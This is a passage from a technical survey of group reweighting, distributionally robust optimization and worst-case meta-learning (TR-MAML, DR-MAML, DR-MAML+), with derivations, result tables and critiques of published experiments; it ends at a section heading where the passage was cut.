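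DP-SGD limits the length of each example's gradient, which conflicts with reweighting. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and an image from a rare group has a gradient of length 0.8. Multiplying its loss by 21 raises that length to 16.8, but DP-SGD then cuts it to 1, so the image's influence grows by only a quarter.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) gives a group more weight by drawing more of its examples in each batch. A person in a small group then contributes to more updates, which would reveal more about them. To compensate, the method lowers the maximum gradient length for groups it samples more often.

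They compared this with DP-SGD and with multiplying the losses, all at ε = 1. The data sets were handwritten digits with few eights, CelebA with gender as the label, and bank records for detecting fraud. The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by the average over groups, in percent.

| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4 / 84.8 | 16.7 / 67.8 | 0.9 / 50.0 |
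| Multiplied losses | 62.8 / 74.7 | 28.3 / 72.5 | 44.9 / 56.2 |
| Adaptive sampling | 75.2 / 86.3 | 64.4 / 75.9 | 46.3 / 57.8 |

Adaptive sampling did best on all three data sets, though its lead over multiplied losses on bank fraud was within the variation between runs. Its worst-group accuracy on bank fraud was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The averages count each group equally, so they do not measure overall accuracy in a population where the rare groups stay rare.

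Private training caps each person's influence on the model. This also limits the total influence of a very small group, so larger groups can overwhelm it, and no sampling rule can remove that limit. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues did not reach the limit in their experiments, where the smallest group of digits had 474 examples. By comparison, the Waterbirds dataset has only 56 examples of waterbirds on land.

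## Why can reweighting leave a large network almost unchanged?

When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA until the networks fitted the training data, ERM and group DRO gave the same worst-group accuracy. Example weights matter when a model can't fit every example, because they determine where it makes its errors. A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit them all. Many parameter settings then have zero training loss, and under some conditions gradient descent ends at the same one whatever the example weights are.

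### Two examples and three parameters

The simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts θ·x for an input x. With weights qᵢ, targets yᵢ and half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

The expression in brackets is a number, so each step adds some multiple of each input to θ. The weights change only these multiples. If θ starts at zero, it therefore always has the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

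Now suppose training fits every example perfectly, so θ·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. This gives n equations for the n unknowns cᵢ. If no input is a linear combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution, which does not depend on the weights because they do not appear in the equations.

The solution is also the shortest vector that fits the data exactly, because any other exact fit equals this solution plus a vector v at right angles to every input, which adds |v|² to the squared length.

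For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. Combinations of the inputs have the form (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂), and a perfect fit requires 2c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ + 2c₂ = −1. The only solution is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, so θ = (1, −1, 0). The vector (2, 0, −1) fits equally well, but it is longer and gradient descent from zero cannot reach it.

The table shows θ during training with a step size of 0.5.

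| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25, 0.00) | (0.45, −0.05, 0.40) |
| 10 | (0.94, −0.94, 0.00) | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

After ten steps with unequal weights, the model predicts 0.96 for the first example and only −0.30 for the second. After 100 steps, the two columns no longer differ.

Reweighting can leave a large network almost unchanged even if the weights change at every step, as in group DRO, provided training still reaches a perfect fit. This doesn't apply when an example's weight stays at zero, because the model then never has to fit that example.

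### Classification: a direction instead of a point

In classification, the logistic loss approaches zero without reaching it. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, so they grow without limit. Its decisions depend only on the direction of θ, which tends to the direction with the largest margin:

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i)$$

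Here the labels yᵢ are 1 or −1, and the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The weights again do not appear. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of three is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies do not move this boundary.

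The shape of the loss explains the general case. For a large z = y(θ·x), the logistic loss is about e^(−z), so a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering z by log 100, or about 4.6. Lowering z by that much is a large change when z is 5 but a negligible one when z is 5,000.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this result for fixed weights. Its bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

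### What happened in real networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton had already observed the effect in practice. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the classes from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weight ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training.

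The effect faded slowly. People typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes over the training data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

### A theorem for changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training. Generalized reweighting includes any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step to lower the weighted loss, such as ERM, fixed weights, CVaR and group DRO.

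For linear regression, they prove the result derived above. They also show that training reaches a perfect fit if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. CVaR can violate the second condition, since it gives many examples a weight of zero, but the result still applies if CVaR training fits every example.

They then extend the linear argument to very wide, fully connected networks. It applies approximately because the parameters of such a network barely move during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the changes in them. The gradient of the output at the start of training replaces the input x. For the squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting parameters differ by at most order 1/width^(1/4), so the bound halves when the network becomes 16 times as wide.

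Reweighting still has little effect when a small L2 penalty is added. If the final training loss is below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most an amount of order √ε. In the two-example problem with weights 0.9 and 0.1, adding 0.0005 times the squared length of θ to the loss gives predictions of 0.999 and −0.990, almost the same as with no penalty. A penalty 100 times as large gives 0.92 and −0.42, so the weights now matter, but the model no longer fits the training data.

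Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a small one. With a penalty 100 times larger, they reached different parameters, and the training loss stayed above zero.

The theory for classification is less complete. A linear model trained with the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction if the example weights settle at positive values. For wide networks, the proof requires an L2 penalty, because without one the parameters grow until the linear approximation fails.

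### When DRO and ERM rank classifiers the same way

DRO can also return the same classifier as ERM when no model fits the data perfectly. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studied DRO that reweights individual examples, with the weights restricted to a set such as a chi-square or KL ball.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The worst-case reweighting moves weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes the classifier makes. For a chi-square ball with ρ = 0.5, an average error rate of e gives a worst-case error of e + √(e(1 − e)), so 5% becomes 27% and 10% becomes 40%. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on average therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

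Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO can still produce the decisions that are best for the training distribution when data is unlimited and the classifier can take any form. With limited data and two classes, a DRO solution also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, and the steeper loss makes the solution more sensitive to outliers.

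Their remedy is to give all examples in a group the same weight. Two classifiers with equally many mistakes can then have different worst-case errors, because one of them may make most of its mistakes in a single group. On the Adult data set of census records, with the two classes as groups, they compared three linear models:

| Training | Average error | Worst-case error when class proportions change |
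|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO over single examples | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO over groups | 18.7% | 19.1% |

The equivalence is not exact in practice. In the DORO experiments, CVaR without groups did much better than ERM on the worst group in CelebA.

### Ways to make the weights matter

Early stopping ends training before the model fits every example. In the two-example problem, this means stopping after ten steps instead of 100. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

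In their simplified model, the time needed to learn to distinguish two classes is inversely proportional to the square root of the class size, so classes ten times as large are learned about three times as fast. Weights inversely proportional to that square root remove the difference in speed but don't change the solution that training eventually reaches.

A strong L2 penalty has a similar effect, because it prevents the network from fitting the data perfectly and keeps the parameters from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout did not. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalize large parameters. Byrd and Lipton point out that the weights' influence then depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and they ask whether there is a principled way to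 choose either.

Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes or groups, which removes equations from the linear system. Without its second example, the two-example problem has the solution (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 0.5 for the missing example instead of −1. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding images from one class changed their network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. Drawing rare examples more often has the same problem as reweighting, because the network still has to fit the same examples.

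Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss so that it falls like 1/z when the margin z is large. A weight of ten turns 1/z into 10/z, which is the loss of an unweighted example with a tenth of the margin. This factor of ten does not shrink as the parameters grow, so the weights affect the parameters' final direction.

Under their theory, the weight for two imbalanced classes should be close to the cube of the imbalance ratio, or about 1,000 when the ratio is ten to one. They tested the loss on images of cats and dogs at that ratio and on a small subset of CelebA. They trained without regularization and continued after the network reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

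*Vector scaling* has a similar effect. It multiplies the network's outputs by a different factor for each class or group. If the factor for a rare class is half that for a common one, examples of the rare class need twice the margin to reach the same loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves for linear models that such factors lead to larger margins for minority classes. Adding a constant to the outputs has no lasting effect, for the same reason that reweighting has none.

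Vector scaling needs careful tuning. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, Wang and colleagues first measured 58.6% accuracy with the published range of settings. A wider search raised this by 10%, and vector scaling then beat their own loss by 2%.

Retraining the last layer on held-out data works because this layer has relatively few parameters and often cannot fit all the new examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that gives two classes equal error. If π is the minority's share of the data, r is the ratio of majority to minority examples and δ is the number of features per example, the weight is

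$$r+(r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

With a 20% minority and five examples per feature, this gives a weight of 7, compared with 4 from the class ratio alone. With 2.5 or fewer examples per feature, no weight makes the errors equal. The formula assumes a squared loss and classes with bell-shaped distributions, but Stromberg and colleagues also found on CelebA that smaller retraining sets needed larger weights.

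### Which assumptions fail in practice?

The theorem for wide networks requires the features to stay almost fixed during training, but practical networks learn new features. It also assumes fully connected layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes the convolutional networks used in most image experiments. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not hold for networks in general.

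The maximum-margin result extends beyond linear models. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a version for a class of large networks in which doubling every parameter quadruples the output. In these networks too, fixed positive weights don't change the maximum-margin problem, but if the problem has several solutions, the weights can affect which one training reaches.

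The theory and practice also differ in training time. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps, and the direction still had not converged to the maximum-margin one. When training stops well short of the limit, the example weights can still have some influence on the network.

A perfect fit may also be impossible. If two identical inputs have targets of 1 and −1, the best prediction is their weighted average, which is 0 with equal weights and 0.8 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces to classical statistics the related point that weights matter if the model cannot represent the true relationship. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) cites work arguing that the negative results for large models come from tests in which the model could represent that relationship.

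The title *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* is broader than the paper's theorems, which apply to long training with little regularization. But group DRO's large gains on CelebA and MultiNLI came with a strong regularization penalty or early stopping.

### Does the argument reach meta-learning?

In meta-learning, the loss comes from query data after the model has adapted to a support set, so the linear argument doesn't apply directly. For MAML with a linear model and one adaptation step, however, the problem becomes ordinary linear regression again. With one support example (x_s, y_s) and one query example (x_q, y_q), the error on the query after adaptation is a·θ − b, where

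$$a=x_q-\alpha(x_q\cdot x_s)\,x_s,\qquad b=y_q-\alpha(x_q\cdot x_s)\,y_s$$

Adaptation changes the input and the target, but the error is still linear in the starting parameters θ. *Theoretical Characterization of the Generalization Performance of Overfitted Meta-Learning* (Ju, Liang and Shroff, 2023) derives the general form for any number of examples. When there are more parameters than query examples across all the training tasks, many values of θ give zero loss, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

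Ju and colleagues do not consider task weights, but the same algebra applies to them. A task's weight multiplies its contribution to each gradient step, so θ remains a combination of the vectors a. If these vectors are linearly independent, all positive task weights that lead to a perfect fit should lead to the same starting point.

The extension to deep networks is more speculative. *Global Convergence and Generalization Bound of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Deep Neural Nets* (2020) shows that very wide networks trained by gradient-based meta-learning reach zero-gap optima and behave like a kernel regression, which is linear in a fixed set of features. This suggests that task weights would have no effect on the solution there either, but that is an inference, not a published theorem.

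A perfect fit is also harder to reach in meta-learning, because the same starting point has to work after adaptation to every training task. The 1,200 training characters in Omniglot form about 20 trillion sets of five, and a network trained on newly generated tasks may never fit them all, in which case task weights should continue to matter. The weights are more likely to lose their effect when training reuses a small, fixed collection of tasks and the query loss approaches zero even on the hardest ones.

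## What happens when meta-learning is trained on its hardest tasks?

Training a meta-learner for its hardest tasks helps most on the kinds of task it has trained on, and less on new kinds. In the best-known experiment, Collins and colleagues used task-robust MAML (TR-MAML), which trains for the worst kind of task. It raised accuracy on the worst training alphabet in Omniglot from 33.9% to 82.4%, and on the worst new alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4%. A later method, DR-MAML, trains on a chosen fraction of each batch, made up of its hardest tasks. It usually lowers average accuracy less than TR-MAML does, but it doesn't always protect the worst kind of task as well.

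### One weight for each kind of task

TR-MAML is group DRO with MAML's loss. Each group contains all the few-shot tasks of one kind, such as those whose characters come from the same alphabet. Collins and colleagues call the whole group a "task" and each few-shot problem in it a "task instance". The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,F_i(\theta)$$

Here Fᵢ(θ) is the average query loss on tasks of kind i after one adaptation step from the starting weights θ. The numbers pᵢ are nonnegative and sum to one. Grouping the tasks makes the problem manageable, because Omniglot has 25 training alphabets but trillions of possible sets of characters.

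All n kinds start with the same weight, and each update then has three steps:

1. Draw C kinds at random, each with equal probability, and one task of each kind. Adapt to each task and compute its query loss.
2. Take a gradient step on θ, multiplying each task's gradient by npᵢ/C.
3. Add ηn/C times the query loss to the weight of each kind drawn, where η is a step size. Then replace the weights with the nearest ones that are nonnegative and sum to one.

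The last replacement subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, whereas the exponential updates in group DRO never make a weight exactly zero.

With these rules, as long as no weight has reached zero, each update changes a kind's weight on average by η times its loss minus the mean loss over all kinds. In the 20-way Omniglot experiment, η was 0.00001 and training lasted 60,000 updates. If an alphabet's loss stayed 0.1 above the mean throughout, its weight would therefore rise only from 4% to 10%.

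TR-MAML took about as long to run as MAML. For convex losses, Collins and colleagues prove that halving the allowed error takes about four times as many gradient computations, which is the best possible rate. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, it takes up to 32 times as many. A reviewer of their paper called the non-convex rate "far from practical".

### What the guarantee covers

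TR-MAML's guarantee relies on the fact that no mixture of the training kinds of task can have a higher expected loss than the worst kind. TR-MAML minimizes the worst kind's loss on the training data, which lowers this limit for every possible mixture.

The theorem adds two terms because training uses a finite number of tasks. The first shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of tasks of each kind. The second, called Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the adapted model could fit random noise. The same reviewer objected that Collins and colleagues do not calculate the size of this second term, so the theorem gives no number that a user could check.

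The reviewer also considered mixtures of training tasks an unrealistic setting. A mixture of Greek and Latin tasks, in any proportions, contains no Tibetan letters. The theorem therefore covers changes in the proportions of the training tasks (subpopulation shift), but few-shot learning is usually tested on new classes.

### Sine curves: the weights on their own

In the sine-curve experiment, the network receives five or ten points from each curve. Collins and colleagues divided amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 into 490 intervals, each 0.01 wide. They trained on the 95 intervals below 1.05 and the 5 above 4.95, then tested on all 490.

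This leaves 390 test kinds, or 80%, with amplitudes that never occurred in training. A mixture of curves with amplitudes of 1 and 5 contains no curve with an amplitude of 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to these kinds, and any improvement on them is an experimental finding.

With five points per curve, TR-MAML reduced the mean squared error on the worst kind from 3.89 to 2.82, and the average error rose from 1.02 to 1.09. With ten points, the worst error fell from 2.57 to 1.68 and the average rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages overlap in both cases.

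Both methods drew every training kind equally often here, so this is a fairly clean test of the weights. The worst-case figures are noisy, however, because the 5,000 test tasks cover 490 kinds, or about ten tasks per kind. The highest of 490 noisy averages will tend to be too high for both methods.

A second reviewer of the work by Collins and colleagues explained why average performance might suffer. Once the loss on an easy kind of task falls below the loss on the hardest kind, lowering it further doesn't improve the objective. The network could often do better on the easy curves, but training doesn't push it to.

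### Omniglot: weights and sampling together

For Omniglot, Collins and colleagues trained on 25 alphabets and tested on 20 new ones. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "by frequency" average weights each training alphabet by how often MAML draws it, and the other averages weight all alphabets equally.

| Problem and method | Training, by frequency | Training, equal weights | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, average | Worst new alphabet |
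|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot, MAML | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| 5-way 1-shot, TR-MAML | 97.4 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| 10-way 5-shot, MAML | 99.1 | 95.0 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| 10-way 5-shot, TR-MAML | 98.5 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| 20-way 1-shot, MAML | 99.2 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
| 20-way 1-shot, TR-MAML | 92.2 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| 20-way 5-shot, MAML | 99.7 | 86.4 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 67.9 |
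| 20-way 5-shot, TR-MAML | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

TR-MAML's effect on average accuracy across the training alphabets depends on how the alphabets are weighted. In the 20-way 1-shot problem, TR-MAML lowered average accuracy by 7.0 points when alphabets were weighted by frequency, but raised it by 13.5 points when they were weighted equally.

On new alphabets, it gained 6.7 points on average in the same problem. But average accuracy on new alphabets fell from 85.9% to 83.6% in the 10-way 1-shot problem and barely changed in the 5-way problem.

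The comparison with MAML has a serious flaw, because TR-MAML drew all alphabets equally often, while MAML favoured the large ones, which can form more character sets. A run of 60,000 updates with eight tasks each uses 480,000 tasks, and TR-MAML draws about 19,200 of them from each alphabet. In 20-way training, MAML would almost certainly draw no tasks from a 20-character alphabet if the training set also had a 40-character one.

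Equal sampling alone would therefore give rare alphabets far more influence, even if every pᵢ stayed at 1/25. A MAML run with equal sampling would separate the two effects. The second reviewer asked Collins and colleagues for a comparison of this kind, but their paper doesn't include one in the main text or the appendix.

Equal sampling probably explains a large part of the Omniglot gain. On new alphabets, TR-MAML helped most on the 20-way problems, where MAML's sampling is most uneven. The adaptive weights also change slowly at the chosen step size. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, equal sampling without adaptive weights achieved most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA.

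This would also help explain how TR-MAML, which trains for the worst case, can beat MAML on average over new alphabets. A third reviewer suspected that MAML had overfitted its training tasks. MAML in effect learned from a few large alphabets, while TR-MAML learned from all 25. The area chair asked Collins and colleagues to analyse TR-MAML's better average further.

### An alphabet that nobody can learn

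The reviewers objected mainly to the use of the maximum. One called the objective brittle rather than robust, because a single task that is too hard could make the approach pointless. The area chair likewise noted that when kinds of task differ in difficulty, the maximum depends only on the hardest.

Suppose one of the 25 alphabets has random labels. In a 20-way problem, a model can do no better than give every character a probability of 5%, for a loss of log 20, or 3.0. If the loss on every other alphabet is 0.1, TR-MAML's published update rule would move all the weight to the random alphabet after about 35,000 of the 60,000 updates, and the other 24 alphabets would have no influence on the rest of training.

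CVaR limits this damage, because at level 0.5 it would cap the random alphabet at 8% of the weight. This is one reason to train on a worst fraction of tasks instead of the single worst kind.

### Training on the worst part of each batch

DR-MAML, the method of Wang and colleagues, minimizes the CVaR of the task losses. The exact threshold for the worst fraction changes with the model, and finding it would require the loss on every possible task. Their program therefore estimates it from the current batch:

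1. Draw a batch of tasks, adapt to each one and compute its query loss.
2. Rank the losses and keep the worst fraction, 1 − α.
3. Update the starting weights using only the gradients from those tasks.

For sine curves with five points, each batch had 50 tasks and α was 0.7, so the 15 worst tasks determined each update. For Omniglot, α was 0.5 and the program used the worst 8 of 16 tasks. For mini-ImageNet, it used the worst 2 of 4.

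DR-MAML doesn't need predefined kinds of task, so it suits problems where difficulty varies continuously. The second reviewer of TR-MAML had pointed out that someone must decide how finely to divide a continuous range of difficulty. But because DR-MAML ranks individual tasks, the worst fraction can include tasks from easy alphabets that have an unlucky support set.

The table shows mean squared errors on the 490 kinds of sine curve, so lower is better. The last row is what Wang and colleagues call Group DRO, a version that keeps all the tasks in the batch and weights them by the exponential of their losses.

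| Method | 5 points, average | 5 points, worst | 10 points, average | 10 points, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| TR-MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| DR-MAML | 0.89 | 2.91 | 0.54 | 1.70 |
| Exponential weights | 0.91 | 3.57 | 0.61 | 1.90 |

Wang and colleagues list TR-MAML's worst error with five points as 2.28. The original paper gives 2.82 with the same margin of error, so two digits were probably swapped. Using the original figure reduces TR-MAML's lead over DR-MAML from 0.63 to 0.09, which is far smaller than the margin of error. On this test, DR-MAML is about as good as TR-MAML in the worst case and clearly better on average.

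DR-MAML also had the lowest average error of the three methods over the worst 30% of kinds. With ten points, its error was 0.96, compared with 1.27 for TR-MAML and 1.13 for exponential weights. With five points, the three were close, at 1.76, 1.79 and 1.83.

DR-MAML also has a lower average error than MAML, even though MAML trains for the average. MAML's average is over the training curves, only 5% of which are hard, while four-fifths of the kinds of test curve have larger amplitudes than the easy training curves. At α = 0.7, CVaR can raise the weight of the hard curves from 5% to at most 17%, which brings training somewhat closer to the test. Wang and colleagues also attribute the gain to the shift between training and test tasks.

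The comparison is not entirely even, because DR-MAML drew twice as many tasks per update as Collins and colleagues used for MAML and TR-MAML. It drew 50 rather than 25 with five points per curve, and 16 rather than 8 on Omniglot.

### Where the worst fraction is not the worst kind

DR-MAML's results on Omniglot were weaker. In the 20-way 1-shot problem, its accuracy on the worst training alphabet was 57.9%, above MAML's 33.9% but below TR-MAML's 82.4%. On new alphabets it had the highest average accuracy, 74.6%, but its accuracy on the worst one was 51.0%, compared with 58.4% for TR-MAML.

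Wang and colleagues were surprised that the tail had not improved more. Sampling may be part of the reason, since selecting tasks within a batch cannot help an alphabet that rarely appears in one. TR-MAML samples alphabets equally, so such an alphabet would appear as often as any other, even before weighting.

On mini-ImageNet, DR-MAML did best on every measure. The 64 training classes were divided at random into eight groups of six to ten classes, and the test classes into four. Each 5-way 1-shot task used classes from only one group. The table gives accuracy in percent.

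| Method | Training groups, average | Worst training group | New groups, average | Worst new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| TR-MAML | 63.2 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| DR-MAML | 70.2 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Exponential weights | 67.0 | 56.6 | 49.1 | 46.6 |

The worst training group gained 15.4 points, but the worst new group gained only 2.4. New groups gained 2.8 points on average, so they improved by similar amounts, and the gap between the average and the worst did not narrow.

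The set-up also limits what can be learned from the worst group's results. The classes are grouped at random, so a group has no common feature that makes it hard, and with only four test groups, the worst is not far from the average. A group of six classes can form only 6 different sets of five, while a group of ten can form 252. If MAML drew groups in proportion to these numbers, as it did on Omniglot, the largest group would account for 38% of its training and the smallest for under 1%. The area chair for Collins and colleagues' paper noted that using eight training groups and four test groups departed from the standard set-up, and encouraged them to add results on the standard one.

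Some of the published tail averages for the older methods cannot be right. For MAML on the new mini-ImageNet groups, Wang and colleagues report 44.6% for the worst half of the groups and 44.7% for the worst single group, but the worst half consists of two groups, and their average cannot be lower than the worse of the two. For MAML's 20-way training on Omniglot, they report 80.9% for the worst half of the alphabets, although Collins and colleagues measured only 76.5% over all of them. The averages and worst cases probably come from the earlier experiments, and the tail figures from new runs.

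### How small a fraction, and from how large a batch?

On sine curves, raising α brought DR-MAML's results closer to TR-MAML's, as expected. For α up to about 0.8, DR-MAML's average error was lower than that of both MAML and TR-MAML in most cases, so α did not need careful tuning.

On mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell sharply on average, in the tail and in the worst case when Wang and colleagues raised α above 0.5. They offer two explanations: updates based on very few tasks are unstable, and a small batch gives a poor estimate of the threshold. With four tasks in a batch, α = 0.5 leaves two tasks for the update and α = 0.75 leaves one.

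With a small batch, DR-MAML also selects many of the wrong tasks. At α = 0.5, it is meant to train on the harder half of all tasks, but some batches contain mostly easy tasks. When it selects the two worst of four random tasks, about 19% of the selected tasks come from the easier half. With 16 tasks in a batch, the share is about 10%. DR-MAML with a very small batch is thus closer to ordinary MAML than one would expect from its stated level.

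As the batch size grew, the average error on sine curves fell and then rose again, while the classification tests showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues list choosing the batch size as an unsolved practical problem.

Selection did better than exponential weights on all the measures in both experiments, but the comparison is not conclusive. Its lead on the new mini-ImageNet groups was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, which the researchers call insignificant. The performance of exponential weights also depends on the temperature, so results from a single setup are weak evidence of how well they could do.

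### Other learners and robot navigation

The same selection works with other meta-learning methods. In a conditional neural process, one network turns the support set into a short numerical summary, and another uses that summary to predict the remaining points, so the model takes no gradient steps on a new task. Wang and colleagues trained such models on randomly generated curves and tested each model on 64 new curves. The scores are log-likelihoods per point, so higher is better.

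| Training | Average | Worst half | Worst curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.22 | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| Worst case | −0.80 | −0.87 | −1.08 |
| Worst half | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.74 |

Training on the worst half improved the tail without reducing the average. Training for the worst case sharply reduced the average, yet helped the worst curve less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of min-max optimizers. Minimizing the maximum loss during training therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest maximum loss on new tasks.

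Worst-case training failed more clearly in a navigation problem, where a simulated robot has to learn to reach a new goal after a little exploration. Over 100 goals, the average reward was −16.6 for MAML, −15.3 for DR-MAML and −36.8 for TR-MAML, which trains for the worst case. On the worst goal, the rewards were −46.9, −46.7 and −81.3, respectively. DR-MAML also did better than MAML on the worst half of the goals, with a reward of −21.6 compared with −24.2. It did no better on the worst goal, where the difference was much smaller than the variation of three to four points between runs.

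### Does the selection settle down?

DR-MAML keeps changing which tasks count as hard, so it isn't obvious that training converges. Lv and colleagues describe the training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first player picks the fraction of tasks on which the current model does worst, and the second changes the model to lower the loss on those tasks.

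They prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to a local equilibrium. Finding a global one is computationally intractable. When the steps are small, the condition for convergence near the solution is that the curvature of the loss exceeds the rate at which the gradient shifts because a change in the parameters changes the selected tasks. The curvature pulls the parameters towards the solution.

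For example, suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction, the second quantity is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. At the proven rate, the distance to the solution shrinks by 5% per step, compared with 10% if the selected tasks stayed the same. The theorem assumes that the selection changes smoothly with the parameters. In a real batch, each task is either selected or not, so the theorem describes an idealized version of training.

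The game also differs slightly from the original goal of DRO, which is to find the model with the lowest worst-case loss over task distributions. The game instead finds the task distribution for which the lowest achievable loss is highest. The two problems can have different solutions when the loss is non-convex, so an equilibrium of the game may not have the lowest possible CVaR. Lv and colleagues call the game an approximate interpretation.

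Their paper also bounds the tail loss for unseen tasks, but the bound is uninformative at the values of α used in the experiments. One of its terms is α/(1 − α) times the largest possible loss, and this term does not shrink as the number of tasks grows. At α = 0.5, the term alone equals the largest possible loss, which the tail average can never exceed. At α = 0.7, the term is 2.3 times that loss.

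### A smoother threshold

The practical contribution of Lv and colleagues is a better estimate of the threshold. Their version, DR-MAML+, uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each loss in the batch with a narrow bell curve centred on it and adds up the curves to form a smooth distribution. The threshold is then read from that distribution. In their measurements, this estimate was more accurate than one obtained by ranking the losses, and its error fell faster as the batch grew.

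A better threshold changes an update only if one of the losses in the batch lies between the old threshold and the new one. In the earlier example with ten tasks, ranking at α = 0.7 selects the tasks with losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. Using bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a threshold of about 0.96, which selects the same three tasks.

The gains were modest. On the new mini-ImageNet groups, DR-MAML+ raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 49.9%, accuracy on the worst half from 47.5% to 48.1%, and worst-group accuracy from 47.1% to 47.2%. Lv and colleagues suggest that the small batches left little room for improvement. On sine curves with five points, DR-MAML+ had the lowest error both on average and in the tail. With ten points, it reduced error in the tail, but its average error was slightly higher than DR-MAML's.

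They also tested the method on system identification, where a model learns how a physical system behaves from a few observations. Each task was a pendulum with its own mass and length, both drawn between 0.4 and 1.6, and the support set consisted of 10 or 20 recorded movements. Across 529 unseen pendulums, DR-MAML+ had the lowest errors on average, in the tail and in the worst case. TR-MAML did well on the hardest pendulums but much worse on average, as it had with sine curves.

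In robot navigation, average reward over 80 goals was −21.1 for MAML, −19.6 for DR-MAML and −19.2 for DR-MAML+. On the worst half of the goals, the rewards were −29.2, −28.9 and −28.4. The differences on the worst half are smaller than the variation between runs, so here DR-MAML and DR-MAML+ improved the average more clearly than they improved results on the hardest goals, which they were designed to do.

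### The price of finding the hard tasks

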